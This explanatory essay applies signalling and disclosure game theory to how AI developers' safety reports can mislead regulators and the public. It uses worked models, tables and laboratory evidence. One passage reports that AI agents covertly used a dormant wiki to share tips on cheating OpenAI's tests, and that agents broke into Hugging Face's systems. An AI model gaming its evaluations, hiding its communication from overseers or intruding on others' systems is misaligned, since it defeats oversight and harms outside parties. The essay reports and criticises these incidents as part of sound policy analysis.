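# How AI developers' safety disclosures can mislead regulators and the public

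## Safety disclosure as a game between a developer and its audiences

Companies that build advanced AI models issue safety disclosures describing what the models can do, what harm they might cause and what precautions the company takes. Regulators use these disclosures to decide how heavily to restrict a model, customers to decide whether to use it, and investors to estimate what an accident or a lawsuit might cost. These readers can check little of the information themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that developers hold the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. It draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence, until litigation revealed the facts.

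An AI developer also has reason to want regulators well informed, since an accident with its model would hurt the company too. Economists study such mixtures of shared and opposed interests as games between a sender, who has private information and chooses what to say, and a receiver, who acts on the message. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this idea to AI developers, with workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as the receivers. It defines a signal as any observable behaviour from which others draw conclusions, which includes a company's silences as well as its press releases.

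### What developers disclose

The most familiar disclosure is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards. In an answer collected in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that its cards include outside testers' findings where possible and relevant. For its model o1, those findings came from the evaluation groups Apollo and METR. Apollo tested for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend), and METR tested how well the model worked on its own and did AI research.

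A frontier AI framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. These frameworks differ considerably. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Some frameworks also promise to warn governments privately, some more firmly than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic "will notify" a US government entity if a model needs more than its second level of protection, whereas Google DeepMind "aims to share" information about a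 model that poses unmitigated material risk.

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to a regulator, the AI Office, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes a similar but narrower duty. Much of what developers report never reaches the public. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that large developers send California's emergency office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of models, and that the law does not authorise the office to share them. The public gets an annual aggregate of the incident reports. Companies also disclose information through their staff's blog posts, interviews and testimony, which usually reach more people than the filings do.

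### The players and their payoffs

The standard model of exchanges like safety disclosure comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982). A 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare introduces it with the example of a presidential adviser who knows more than the president and whose preferences lie a little further in one direction than the president's. The developer corresponds to the adviser and the regulator to the president.

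Every such game has a state, a fact that only the sender observes. In this case it is the model's hazard θ, a number from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as dangerous as a model can be). The developer sees θ and sends a message, which might be a system card or a single sentence. The regulator reads the message but does not see θ, and chooses an action: a strictness *a* between 0 (no restriction) and 1 (a ban). Before reading, the regulator has a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the various hazards; afterwards it has a posterior, the same probabilities revised in the light of the message. Payoffs measure how well each side likes the outcome, and it is simplest to write them as losses:

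$$L_{\text{regulator}} = (a-\theta)^2, \qquad L_{\text{developer}} = (a-\theta)^2 + 2ba .$$

The squared term is the shared interest. Rules that are too lax for the hazard end in accidents, rules that are too strict keep a useful product off the market, and both sides lose either way. The term 2*ba*, with *b* greater than zero, belongs to the developer alone and is the price it pays for restriction as such. Completing the square shows what the developer is after:

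$$(a-\theta)^2 + 2ba = \bigl(a-(\theta-b)\bigr)^2 + 2b\theta - b^2 .$$

The last two terms do not depend on *a*, so the developer's loss is smallest at *a* = θ − *b* (or at zero, if *b* exceeds θ). The regulator wants *a* = θ. They agree that a more dangerous model calls for stricter treatment, but the developer prefers a level lower by the constant *b*, the developer's bias.

The developer's and the regulator's interests can largely align. Suppose θ is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1. The developer would prefer a strictness of 0.5, which gives it a loss of 0.11. A fully informed regulator would choose 0.6, which raises the developer's loss only slightly, to 0.12. With no restriction at all, its loss would be 0.36. A developer with a bias this small could therefore lose far more under an uninformed regulator than under an informed one.

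The size of the bias, *b*, therefore matters a great deal. Profit from an early launch raises it, because each month of restriction then costs the developer more. A close rival raises it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that competition pushes companies to race ahead on capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. Liability lowers the bias, as does the prospect of losing customers and reputation in an accident. Suppose each unit of strictness costs the developer 2*c* in profit and saves it 2ℓ in expected damages and lost business. Then *b* = *c* − ℓ. *The California Report* predicts that companies with suspect safety practices will face the most lawsuits where information about those practices is public. So ℓ depends partly on disclosure. A developer that can keep plaintiffs from learning what it knew has a smaller ℓ, and therefore a larger bias, than one that cannot.

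### Equilibrium

In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side does its best given the other's strategy, and the regulator updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. With squared losses, the regulator's best choice is to set *a* equal to the average hazard under its posterior.

Complete trust is not an equilibrium when hazard can take any value from 0 to 1 and the developer bears no direct penalty for what it reports. If the regulator believed every reported figure, a developer with hazard θ would report θ − *b* and get exactly the strictness it wanted, and a regulator that understood this would stop believing the figures. Complete distrust is always an equilibrium. The developer sends the same message whatever it knows, the regulator keeps its prior, and neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Game theorists call this babbling. There can also be equilibria between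 these extremes, in which the developer truthfully reveals only a broad range for the hazard. Sobel and Crawford proved, under some further assumptions, that the regulator does better in the most informative of these equilibria as the two sides' preferences move closer together.

### Lies, half-truths and omissions

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) distinguishes what a message means from how it affects its audience, which everyday talk of "misleading" disclosures does not. A message with an accepted meaning, such as "the hazard is below 0.3", corresponds to a set of possible states. The message is a lie if the true state is outside that set. Otherwise it is true, and it is the whole truth only if the set contains no other state.

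In Sobel's basic model, the sender knows the state, so every false statement is a lie. Real developers can be wrong, so whether they have lied depends on what they observed. For example, a bug in a developer's grading software might mark working cyberattacks as failures, leading the developer to report in its system card that the model cannot write them. (This example is invented, as are the next two.) The statement is false, but the developer has not lied. A developer whose logs show 40 successes in 100 attempts but who reports only 4 has lied, even if no reader believes the number.

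Deception, in Sobel's sense, concerns the reader's beliefs. Write μ(· | *m*) for the receiver's posterior after message *m*. The message is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent some other message *n*, one that leaves the receiver thinking θ possible, such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1,$$

where ρ is a belief that gives the true state no weight at all. In words, *m* leaves the receiver with the belief it could have had, diluted with error.

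A developer can deceive without saying anything false. A system card might accurately report that "the model refused 99 of 100 requests for help in making a pathogen", when the developer knows that the same requests in another language get full answers. If a complete account would have left the regulator 90% sure that the safeguards are weak, and this sentence leaves it 30% sure, then the regulator's belief is a mixture with one-third weight on the better-informed belief (*p* = 1/3) and two-thirds on a mistaken certainty that the safeguards are strong. Sobel notes that psychologists call the use of true statements to deceive "paltering". Conversely, a developer can lie by exaggerating and deceive nobody, if every reader expects the exaggeration and corrects for it exactly.

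OpenAI's handling of a 2026 incident is a documented case of omission. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company's agents used a dormant German wiki to share tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was running on them. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

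OpenAI's defence was that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. In Sobel's terms, this amounts to saying that one more report would not have changed anybody's beliefs much. That is possible in principle, since the company had disclosed a more serious episode in July, in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the July disclosure to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. They evidently did not think they knew enough, and a report of a second incident would have told them something new. OpenAI conceded that more transparency was needed, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected or concerning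 behaviour.

Sobel distinguishes damage from lying and deception. A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. An omission that slightly shifts a regulator's beliefs but doesn't change the regulator's actions is deceptive but not damaging.

### How a rational regulator is misled

A regulator that understands the developer's incentives will discount what it reads, which partly protects it. Suppose that half of all models have hazard 0.2 and half have 0.8, that *b* is 0.2, and that a developer can describe its model only as "acceptable" or "dangerous", with nobody able to check. All developers of the safer models and half the developers of the dangerous ones write "acceptable", while the rest write "dangerous". The regulator knows that one in three "acceptable" models is dangerous, so it sets strictness at 0.4 for "acceptable" and 0.8 for "dangerous".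 A developer with a dangerous model would prefer 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to switch from either message and the pattern is an equilibrium.

The regulator's beliefs are right on average across many models. It expects a hazard of 0.4 after seeing three-quarters of the cards and 0.8 after seeing the rest, so its average expectation is 0.5, the true mean. Bayes' rule guarantees this whenever the regulator correctly understands the developer's strategy. Kartik (2008) makes the same point about exaggeration in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. The receiver expects inflated claims and adjusts for them, so it is not systematically deceived.

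Yet the regulator is badly wrong about particular models. When a developer with hazard 0.8 writes "acceptable", the model gets strictness 0.4, half of what it should have. This happens because of pooling, in which senders with different information send the same message and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The regulator knows this happens, but its only alternative is to ignore all the cards, which would raise its average loss from 0.06 to 0.09. Pooling also hurts developers of the safer models, who get strictness 0.4 where 0.2 would be enough.

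The same bias also allows a fully honest equilibrium and the babbling one. The honest equilibrium holds because the developer of a dangerous model would rather accept 0.8 than be treated as harmless at 0.2. Payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium a regulator and an industry end up in. Once *b* passes 0.3, the honest equilibrium disappears and only uninformative ones remain.

A regulator can also be wrong on average if it misjudges the developer's strategy. Suppose it is used to the honest equilibrium and doesn't notice when a close race raises *b* to 0.4. Every developer of a dangerous model now writes "acceptable". The regulator believes them all and sets 0.2 for every model, although the mean hazard is 0.5. Its average loss is 0.18, twice what it would be if it ignored the cards.

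Sobel reviews several models of such mistakes. In Vincent Crawford's model, some receivers take every statement literally, and sophisticated senders exploit them. In Kristóf Madarász's model, which is closer to a regulator's position, the receiver can pay to audit a claim but wrongly thinks the sender may know what an audit would cost. Receivers with moderately low audit costs then audit too rarely because they think the sender already fears an audit.

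### Control over the evidence, and what a message costs

In the basic game, the developer already knows the hazard and only has to decide what to say, but much of the trouble can come earlier. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall drew on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the practices that obstruct risk transparency into four types. Companies can influence *information generation* (what research gets done and how), control *information visibility* (who inside and outside the firm sees the results), shape *perceived credibility* (how others interpret evidence of risk and how far they trust it), and avoid *acknowledging* the risk at all.

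Visibility and acknowledgement concern the developer's choice of message, and credibility concerns how that message changes the audience's beliefs. Information generation lies outside the basic game because it changes what the developer knows, and a developer that never ran a test has no bad result to hide. The Institute for Law & AI points to a loophole of this kind in SB 53, whose quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to conduct. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly.

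How far a receiver can trust a message also depends on how difficult or risky it would be to send a false one. Saying "We take safety seriously" is easy and carries no risk, and nobody can check the claim, so it is cheap talk. A score on a public test that outsiders can rerun on the released model is close to verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. *Verification Required* (2026) sums up the classic results: cheap talk can become uninformative as the sender's and receiver's aims diverge, but when evidence is easy to check, receivers become suspicious of silence and the truth tends to come out.

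Kartik treats cheap talk and truthful disclosure as two ends of a scale. A sender can misreport, but the penalty or effort involved grows with the size of the lie and is multiplied by a factor *k*. At *k* = 0 the message is cheap talk, and as *k* increases without limit the sender comes close to telling the truth. In between, nearly every sender exaggerates somewhat. An incident report to a regulator belongs in this middle range, because a false one is possible but risks a penalty. A single document can combine statements that are harder to falsify with ones that are easier. Kartik's example is a company that must file an earnings report, which takes effort to manipulate, and can attach any explanation it likes without that effort. A system card similarly presents test results in tables and the developer's account of why they are reassuring in the surrounding text.

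## Assurances that nobody can check

System cards often include judgements alongside the test results, such as "we consider the remaining risk low". Such judgements are cheap talk, but they can still carry some information because the developer's and the regulator's interests partly coincide. How much depends on the developer's bias *b*.

### What an unchecked statement can convey

Suppose that every hazard θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the regulator knows *b*. Sobel and Crawford proved that every equilibrium then has the same form. The developer divides the scale of hazards into intervals and reveals only which interval its model falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a faulty part of the existence proof without changing the result.)

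Take two intervals that meet at a boundary *t*. Developers below *t* write "low hazard" and those above it write "high hazard". The regulator sets strictness at the average hazard of each group, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high". A developer exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "low", so would developers with slightly more dangerous models, and the boundary would have to be higher. This developer's ideal strictness is *t* − *b*, and its loss grows equally fast in both directions, so *t* − *b* must lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

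$$t-b=\frac12\left(\frac t2+\frac{1+t}{2}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\frac12+2b .$$

When *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.7, and strictness is 0.35 after a report of "low hazard" and 0.85 after a report of "high hazard". A developer with hazard 0.7 would prefer a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from each, so it is indifferent between the two reports.

With more messages, the same condition holds at every boundary. Writing the boundaries as *t*₀ = 0, *t*₁, and so on up to *t*ₙ = 1 for *N* messages, it simplifies to

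$$t_{i+1}-t_i=(t_i-t_{i-1})-4b .$$

Each interval is shorter by 4*b* than the one below it. Since the *N* lengths add up to 1, the last and shortest has length 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b*. That length must be positive, which gives the limit on the number of messages:

$$2N(N-1)\,b<1 .$$

For *b* = 0.1 the left side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so an equilibrium can have at most two messages. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of the bias. The remaining variance is the regulator's average squared error, which is also its average loss.

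| Bias *b* | Messages | Boundaries | Strictness | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53, 0.87 | 0.27, 0.70, 0.93 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.35, 0.85 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.45, 0.95 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |

A single unchecked word can therefore reduce the regulator's uncertainty considerably. At *b* = 0.1, it cuts the variance by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. Bad news is also more precise than good news. "High hazard" narrows the possible hazard levels to a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.7 for "low hazard". At *b* = 0.2, the developer says "low hazard" about nine models in ten.

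A developer whose model has hazard 0.65 would like a strictness of 0.55. It describes the model as "low hazard" because the regulator will then set a strictness of 0.35, which is closer to 0.55 than the alternative of 0.85. The regulator would have chosen 0.65 had it known the truth. Its choice is still correct on average, since 0.35 is the mean hazard of all the models described as "low hazard". A model with hazard 0.05 also gets 0.35, so it is restricted too heavily by the same amount as the first model is restricted too lightly. But the extra restriction on the safer model does not protect the people whom the more dangerous one puts at risk.

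The message can mislead without being a lie. What "low hazard" means here depends entirely on how developers use it. Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, that the sender could just as well use the names of football teams. A regulator that has read many system cards may know that developers use "low" for hazards up to 0.7, but a citizen who takes the word in its everyday sense will think the model is much safer than the regulator does.

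Full honesty was possible at *b* = 0.2 in the earlier example with two hazards, but here it fails for any positive bias because a developer can always shade its report a little. This hurts the developer too. The regulator's average strictness is 0.5 in every equilibrium, so the developer's reports cannot lower it. They can only help the regulator match strictness to hazard more closely, which both sides want. Before learning its model's hazard, a developer with *b* = 0.1 expects to lose 0.100 from restriction itself (the term 2*ba*, with *a* averaging 0.5). It expects to lose a further 0.083 from mismatches between strictness and hazard if the regulator ignores its reports, or 0.031 with two messages. It would lose nothing further if it could bind itself to tell the whole truth.

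### When words carry no information

At *b* = 0.25, the boundary between the two messages reaches 1, so "high hazard" no longer covers any cases. At that value and above, the only equilibria are uninformative.

Babbling, in which every developer writes the same text and the regulator ignores it, is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias. A developer might try an unusually frank statement, but the regulator can treat it like the usual text, and then the developer gains nothing by being frank. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture points out that this argument depends on messages being free. If the usual message cost money, a sender would switch to any cheaper one that got the same response.

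Unverifiable statements are even less useful when a developer wants approval whatever the hazard and the regulator can only approve or refuse. If one statement gave a better chance of approval than another, every developer would make it, including those with the most dangerous models. All the statements that developers actually make must therefore lead to the same chance of approval, and the regulator does no better than if it had read none of them. If it approves only models with an expected hazard below 0.4, and the average hazard is 0.5, it refuses every model, even one with a hazard of 0.05 whose developer truthfully reports that figure.

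This result can fail when the regulator has more than two options. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, give the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, and the same numbers can describe a developer with two models. Exactly one of the models, A or B, is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. The regulator can license one model or neither, and will license a model only if it is at least 75% sure that the model is safe. The developer earns 1 if the regulator licenses A, 2 if it licenses B and nothing otherwise.

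If the regulator trusted every recommendation, the developer would always recommend B. But suppose the developer recommends B whenever B is safe and also a third of the time when A is safe. A recommendation of B is then right 75% of the time, which leaves the regulator indifferent between licensing B and licensing neither, so it can license B half the time. The developer then expects to earn 1 from recommending B, the same as it earns for certain from recommending A, so it has no reason to change its pattern. In Lipnowski and Ravid's terms, the developer gains credibility by "degrading self-serving information". The regulator benefits only from the recommendations of A, which go against the developer's preference and are always right.

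A developer can also be credible when it compares hazards. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) showed that an expert whose bias is known can credibly communicate across several dimensions. Suppose a model's hazards in cyberattacks and in biological weapons are independent, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants only to minimize the total strictness of regulation. It tells the regulator only which hazard is greater. The regulator then expects 2/3 for that hazard and 1/3 for the other, and sets strictness to match. Total strictness is 1 whichever hazard the developer names, so the developer gains nothing by lying, and the comparison reduces the regulator's average loss by a third.

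A regulator can't tell from the comparison whether both hazards are high or both are low, which is often what it most needs to know. The comparison also becomes unreliable when the regulator is unsure of the developer's preferences. For example, a developer that earns most of its money from coding tools would rather face restrictions on biology. A regulator that knew the exact strength of this preference could allow for it, but regulators seldom know a company's finances that well. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a result by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in a model of this kind, communication cannot be informative once the receiver is uncertain about the sender's preferences.

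### Reputation

The main reply to these results is that developers publish system cards repeatedly. If a developer is caught giving a false assurance, it may find that nobody believes its next one. Fear of losing that trust could keep it honest, even though nobody can check any single statement when it is published.

Let *g* be what a developer gains once from a false assurance, *v* the value to it of being believed in each later period, and δ the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one. If everyone discovers the lie and never believes the developer again, honesty pays when

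$$g\le \delta v+\delta^2v+\delta^3v+\cdots=\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{g}{g+v}.$$

With *g* = 5 and *v* = 1, δ must be at least 5/6. The weight δ reflects both the developer's impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. Even a perfectly patient developer would need to expect, on average, five more periods in which its credibility mattered.

For routine releases, the condition is much easier to meet. In the worked example with *b* = 0.1, a developer that the regulator fully trusts can gain at most 0.01 by understating its hazard. Losing all of that trust would lower its payoff by 0.083 per period, so honesty holds for any δ above about 0.11. But if one exceptional model matters about forty times as much as an ordinary one, the gain from lying about it is again nearly five times the value of a period's credibility.

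A good record at low stakes is therefore weak evidence about conduct at high stakes. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied receivers who are unsure of a sender's motives and can judge them only by its actions. A sender becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives even a sender with opposed interests a reason to be accurate, until it can gain more by exploiting its reputation than by keeping it. Suppose δ is 0.6, so that future credibility is worth 1.5. A developer that would gain 1 from each lie will keep publishing accurate cards, then mislead the regulator about the first model for which the gain is 5. Until then, its record looks just like that of a developer that would never lie.

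A false assurance also harms a developer's reputation only if others discover it. If they discover it only half the time, the expected punishment halves, and in the example with *g* = 5 the required δ rises from 5/6 to 10/11. Hazards are hard to observe even afterwards. A model with a hazard of 0.65 may cause no accident before its successor replaces it, and the developer can then cite the clean record as proof that its assurance was correct.

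The threat never to listen again is also weak because carrying it out would hurt the regulator, which would lose every later warning. After a lie, both sides would rather make a fresh start, and a developer that foresees this has less to fear. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) proved that when the two sides in endlessly repeated cheap talk can renegotiate in this way, the receiver cannot get close to its preferred outcome, in which the sender tells the truth and the receiver uses it entirely to its own advantage.

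A compromise can survive in which the developer reports truthfully and the regulator, in return, is somewhat less strict than it would prefer to be. The regulator can still credibly punish a lie, but it does so while continuing to use the developer's reports. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's version of Sobel and Crawford's game, translated to this setting, the punishment is that the regulator takes reports of high hazard at face value but treats models reported as safe more strictly than their hazard warrants. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that both sides can eventually observe the true state, which is a strong assumption for AI hazards.

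All this fits poorly with an industry that expects the next few years to decide who wins. A developer that makes one major release a year and expects the contest to end within three years can lose at most three years of credibility by misleading the regulator. In the example, that loss is worth 3 and the gain from misleading is 5. A known end date makes the problem worse, because in the last period the developer has no future credibility to protect. It therefore misleads, and the regulator stops listening. The developer then has no credibility to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

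*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs can undo this backward reasoning and restore reputation effects. If a regulator thinks a developer might be honest on principle, even dishonest developers have a reason to act honestly for a time. Few developers can be sure of the end date either, and most will still need customers and investors afterwards. More frequent releases would also give them more occasions to lose trust, provided that the truth about one model comes out before the next appears. Reputation is thus most useful for routine releases whose faults soon show, and least useful for a model that its developer believes will settle the race.

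### Cheap talk in the laboratory

Experiments can test these predictions directly, because the experimenter sets the bias and knows the state. Cai and Wang (2003; journal version 2006) did this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. In each round, a computer drew a number *s* from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action *a* from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 − 10|*s* − *a*|^1.4 points, and so did best by matching the number. The sender's formula used *s* + *d* in place of *s*, where *d* was the bias, so the sender wanted an action higher by *d*. No two people met more than once, so senders could not build a reputation with a receiver.

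The main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants. The table compares their results with the most informative equilibrium for each value of *d*. A correlation of 1 between number and message means messages revealed the number fully, and 0 means they revealed nothing.

| Bias *d* | Correlation, predicted | Correlation, actual | Receiver's points, predicted | Receiver's points, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
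| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as Sobel and Crawford's theory predicts. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more than it predicts. At *d* = 4, their messages should have carried no information, yet 61% of reports of a 1 were true.

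The extra truth did not help the receivers. At *d* = 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could expect 71.6 points, but actual receivers averaged 65.8. They discounted what they heard, but too little. Senders reported a 9 in 332 of 580 rounds. The true number in those rounds averaged 5.96, while receivers' choices averaged 6.61. When senders reported a 5, the true number averaged 3.25 and receivers' choices averaged 4.29. Senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5.

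Practice made little difference. In a session of 31 rounds at *d* = 4, receivers averaged 67.8 points in the first five rounds and 61.6 in the last six. To test whether receivers were simply deferring to someone better informed, Cai and Wang gave senders a signal that was randomly drawn 10% of the time, but receivers still trusted too much. The best-fitting explanation is that participants differed in how far they reasoned. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed what they heard, while others reasoned a step or two further. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of participants to one of these levels.

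Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated a five-number version of the game with Taiwanese participants and again found that senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium. Behaviour came closer to equilibrium in a simpler version with three numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments. It finds support for the prediction that senders convey less information as their interests diverge from receivers', but little or none for the prediction that they indicate only an interval containing the true number. Senders instead tend to add some amount to the true number, so receivers can infer more than they could in equilibrium.

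Students playing for a few tens of dollars are an imperfect guide to companies whose lawyers and communications staff review each sentence. Such companies probably resemble the more calculating senders in these experiments. Some of the people who write system cards may still tell the truth out of habit or conviction, so an unchecked assurance could be more informative than the developer's bias alone would suggest. But readers benefit only if they know how far to discount it, and at the largest bias Cai and Wang's receivers would have done better to ignore the messages.

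## Leaving out bad results, and what silence reveals

Any developer can write an assurance, whether or not its model is safe, so assurances lose value as the developer's bias grows. A test result that outsiders can check is harder to fake, because a developer with a dangerous model cannot produce a good result. The developer can still leave out a bad result, but in theory this should not help, since readers will notice the gap and assume the worst. Economists call this reasoning unravelling. It depends on several assumptions that AI safety reports often fail to meet.

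### Why silence should give a bad result away

Suppose a laboratory grades each model's safety from A to E and tells only the developer. The grades are equally likely and stand for safety levels *s* (that is, 1 − θ) of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The developer can publish the grade or keep quiet, but cannot alter it. It wants customers to think its model is as safe as possible.

If no developer published its model's grade, customers would assume each model's safety was the average, 0.5. Developers with an A or a B would then gain by publishing. Once they do, the models without published grades are the Cs, Ds and Es, which average 0.3, so developers with a C publish too. The remaining Ds and Es average 0.2, so developers with a D also publish. Only developers with an E stay silent, and customers correctly take silence to mean an E.

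The same thing happens with any set of grades. If developers with different grades all stay silent, the one with the best grade is above the group's average and would do better to publish, so no such group can exist in equilibrium. Jiang works through an example in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, where *s* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The value that buyers infer from silence falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and so on down to zero.

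Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the result in 1981. Milgrom's proof, in *Good News and Bad News*, covers vague reports as well as silence. In it, a salesman may make any true statement about a product, however imprecise. He can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with too low an estimate of the product. But a buyer who reasons correctly is right on average, and estimates that are never too low can be right on average only if they are never too high. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant. If a developer reports that its model "meets or exceeds" a standard, a reader following this logic concludes that the model only just meets it.

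Unravelling also works in the basic game, where the regulator sets strictness and the developer has bias *b*. The regulator sets strictness for any silent group at the group's average hazard. The developer with the least hazardous model in the group then faces more restriction than its hazard warrants, and it wants even less than that hazard warrants, so it publishes. This holds however large *b* is, whereas cheap talk conveyed nothing once *b* reached 0.25. Babbling also disappears, because the regulator can treat every assurance as noise but would harm itself by ignoring a certificate it knows to be genuine.

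This works only if receivers know that the developer has the evidence, publishing is free, nobody can fake a result, and receivers are sceptical about silence. Milgrom pointed out that the first condition is demanding because it means, in effect, that a buyer can verify a seller's statement "I have reported everything I know".

### When nobody knows whether a test was run

A customer who finds no published result for a dangerous capability often cannot tell whether the developer is hiding one or never ran the test. In 1985, Ronald Dye modelled the same kind of doubt among investors about company managers. To apply his model here, let *p* be the probability that a developer has a result, and let *s* measure how favourable that result is. A developer without a result has to stay silent because it cannot prove that it has none. A developer with a result publishes it if *s* is above some threshold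 *t*.

Silence then has two possible sources. With probability 1 − *p* the developer has no result, and its model's expected safety is 1/2. With probability *pt* it has a result below the threshold, and the expected safety is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, so *t* must equal the average safety that customers infer from silence:

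$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac12+pt\cdot\frac t2}{(1-p)+pt}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{pt^2}{2}+(1-p)\,t-\frac{1-p}{2}=0 .$$

| Chance *p* that a developer has a result | Threshold *t* | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |

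When half of developers have a result, most of those that stay silent have nothing to hide, so customers cannot reasonably assume the worst. Customers give silence some "benefit of doubt", as Jiang puts it, and developers with bad results exploit it. If a developer hides that its model has a safety of 0.05, customers rate the model at 0.41. This hurts developers that never ran the test, because customers also rate their models at 0.41, when the average safety of those models is 0.5.

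When a developer doesn't report a test, readers can't be certain that it ran the test as long as *p*, the probability that it did, is below 1, but their doubt shrinks as *p* rises. A developer that has published the same biological-weapons test for each of its last five models very probably ran it on the sixth. If the sixth system card leaves the test out, readers have more reason to worry than they would about a test the developer has never reported. A promise in a frontier AI framework to run a test before every release has the same effect, if readers believe it.

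Outside news can also end the doubt. Jiang notes that bad news from other sources makes firms more likely to disclose their own. OpenAI fit this pattern when it confirmed the German wiki incident once Reuters' report had made silence look like an admission.

A developer that everyone considers careful can hide more results than one that everyone distrusts. The better regulators and the public expect a developer's models to be, the more favourably they interpret its silence, and the better a result has to be before the developer benefits from publishing it.

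### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the assumption that disclosure is free. Everyone knows that the developer has a result, but publishing it costs *c*. A developer at the threshold gets *t* − *c* by publishing and *t*/2 by keeping quiet, since the silent models are spread evenly between 0 and *t*. Setting the two equal gives

$$t-c=\frac t2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=2c .$$

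If the cost of publishing, *c*, is 0.1, developers with safety below 0.2 don't publish. Silent developers have an average safety of 0.1, so a developer at 0.15 would gain only 0.05 by publishing, which is less than the cost. The threshold *t* is twice the cost because a developer at the threshold gains only half of *t* by publishing. Once *c* reaches 0.5, nobody publishes, so observers can't learn anything from a developer's silence.

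At lower costs, receivers in Verrecchia's model know that silence always means a bad result, but not how bad. In Dye's model, a silent developer may have a safe AI system but no test to prove it. A regulator would therefore need to know which situation it was in before responding to silence. If the cost of disclosure is the obstacle, the regulator could offer to receive the result privately, which protects trade secrets. But a private channel would not help when the silence may mean that the developer never ran the test.

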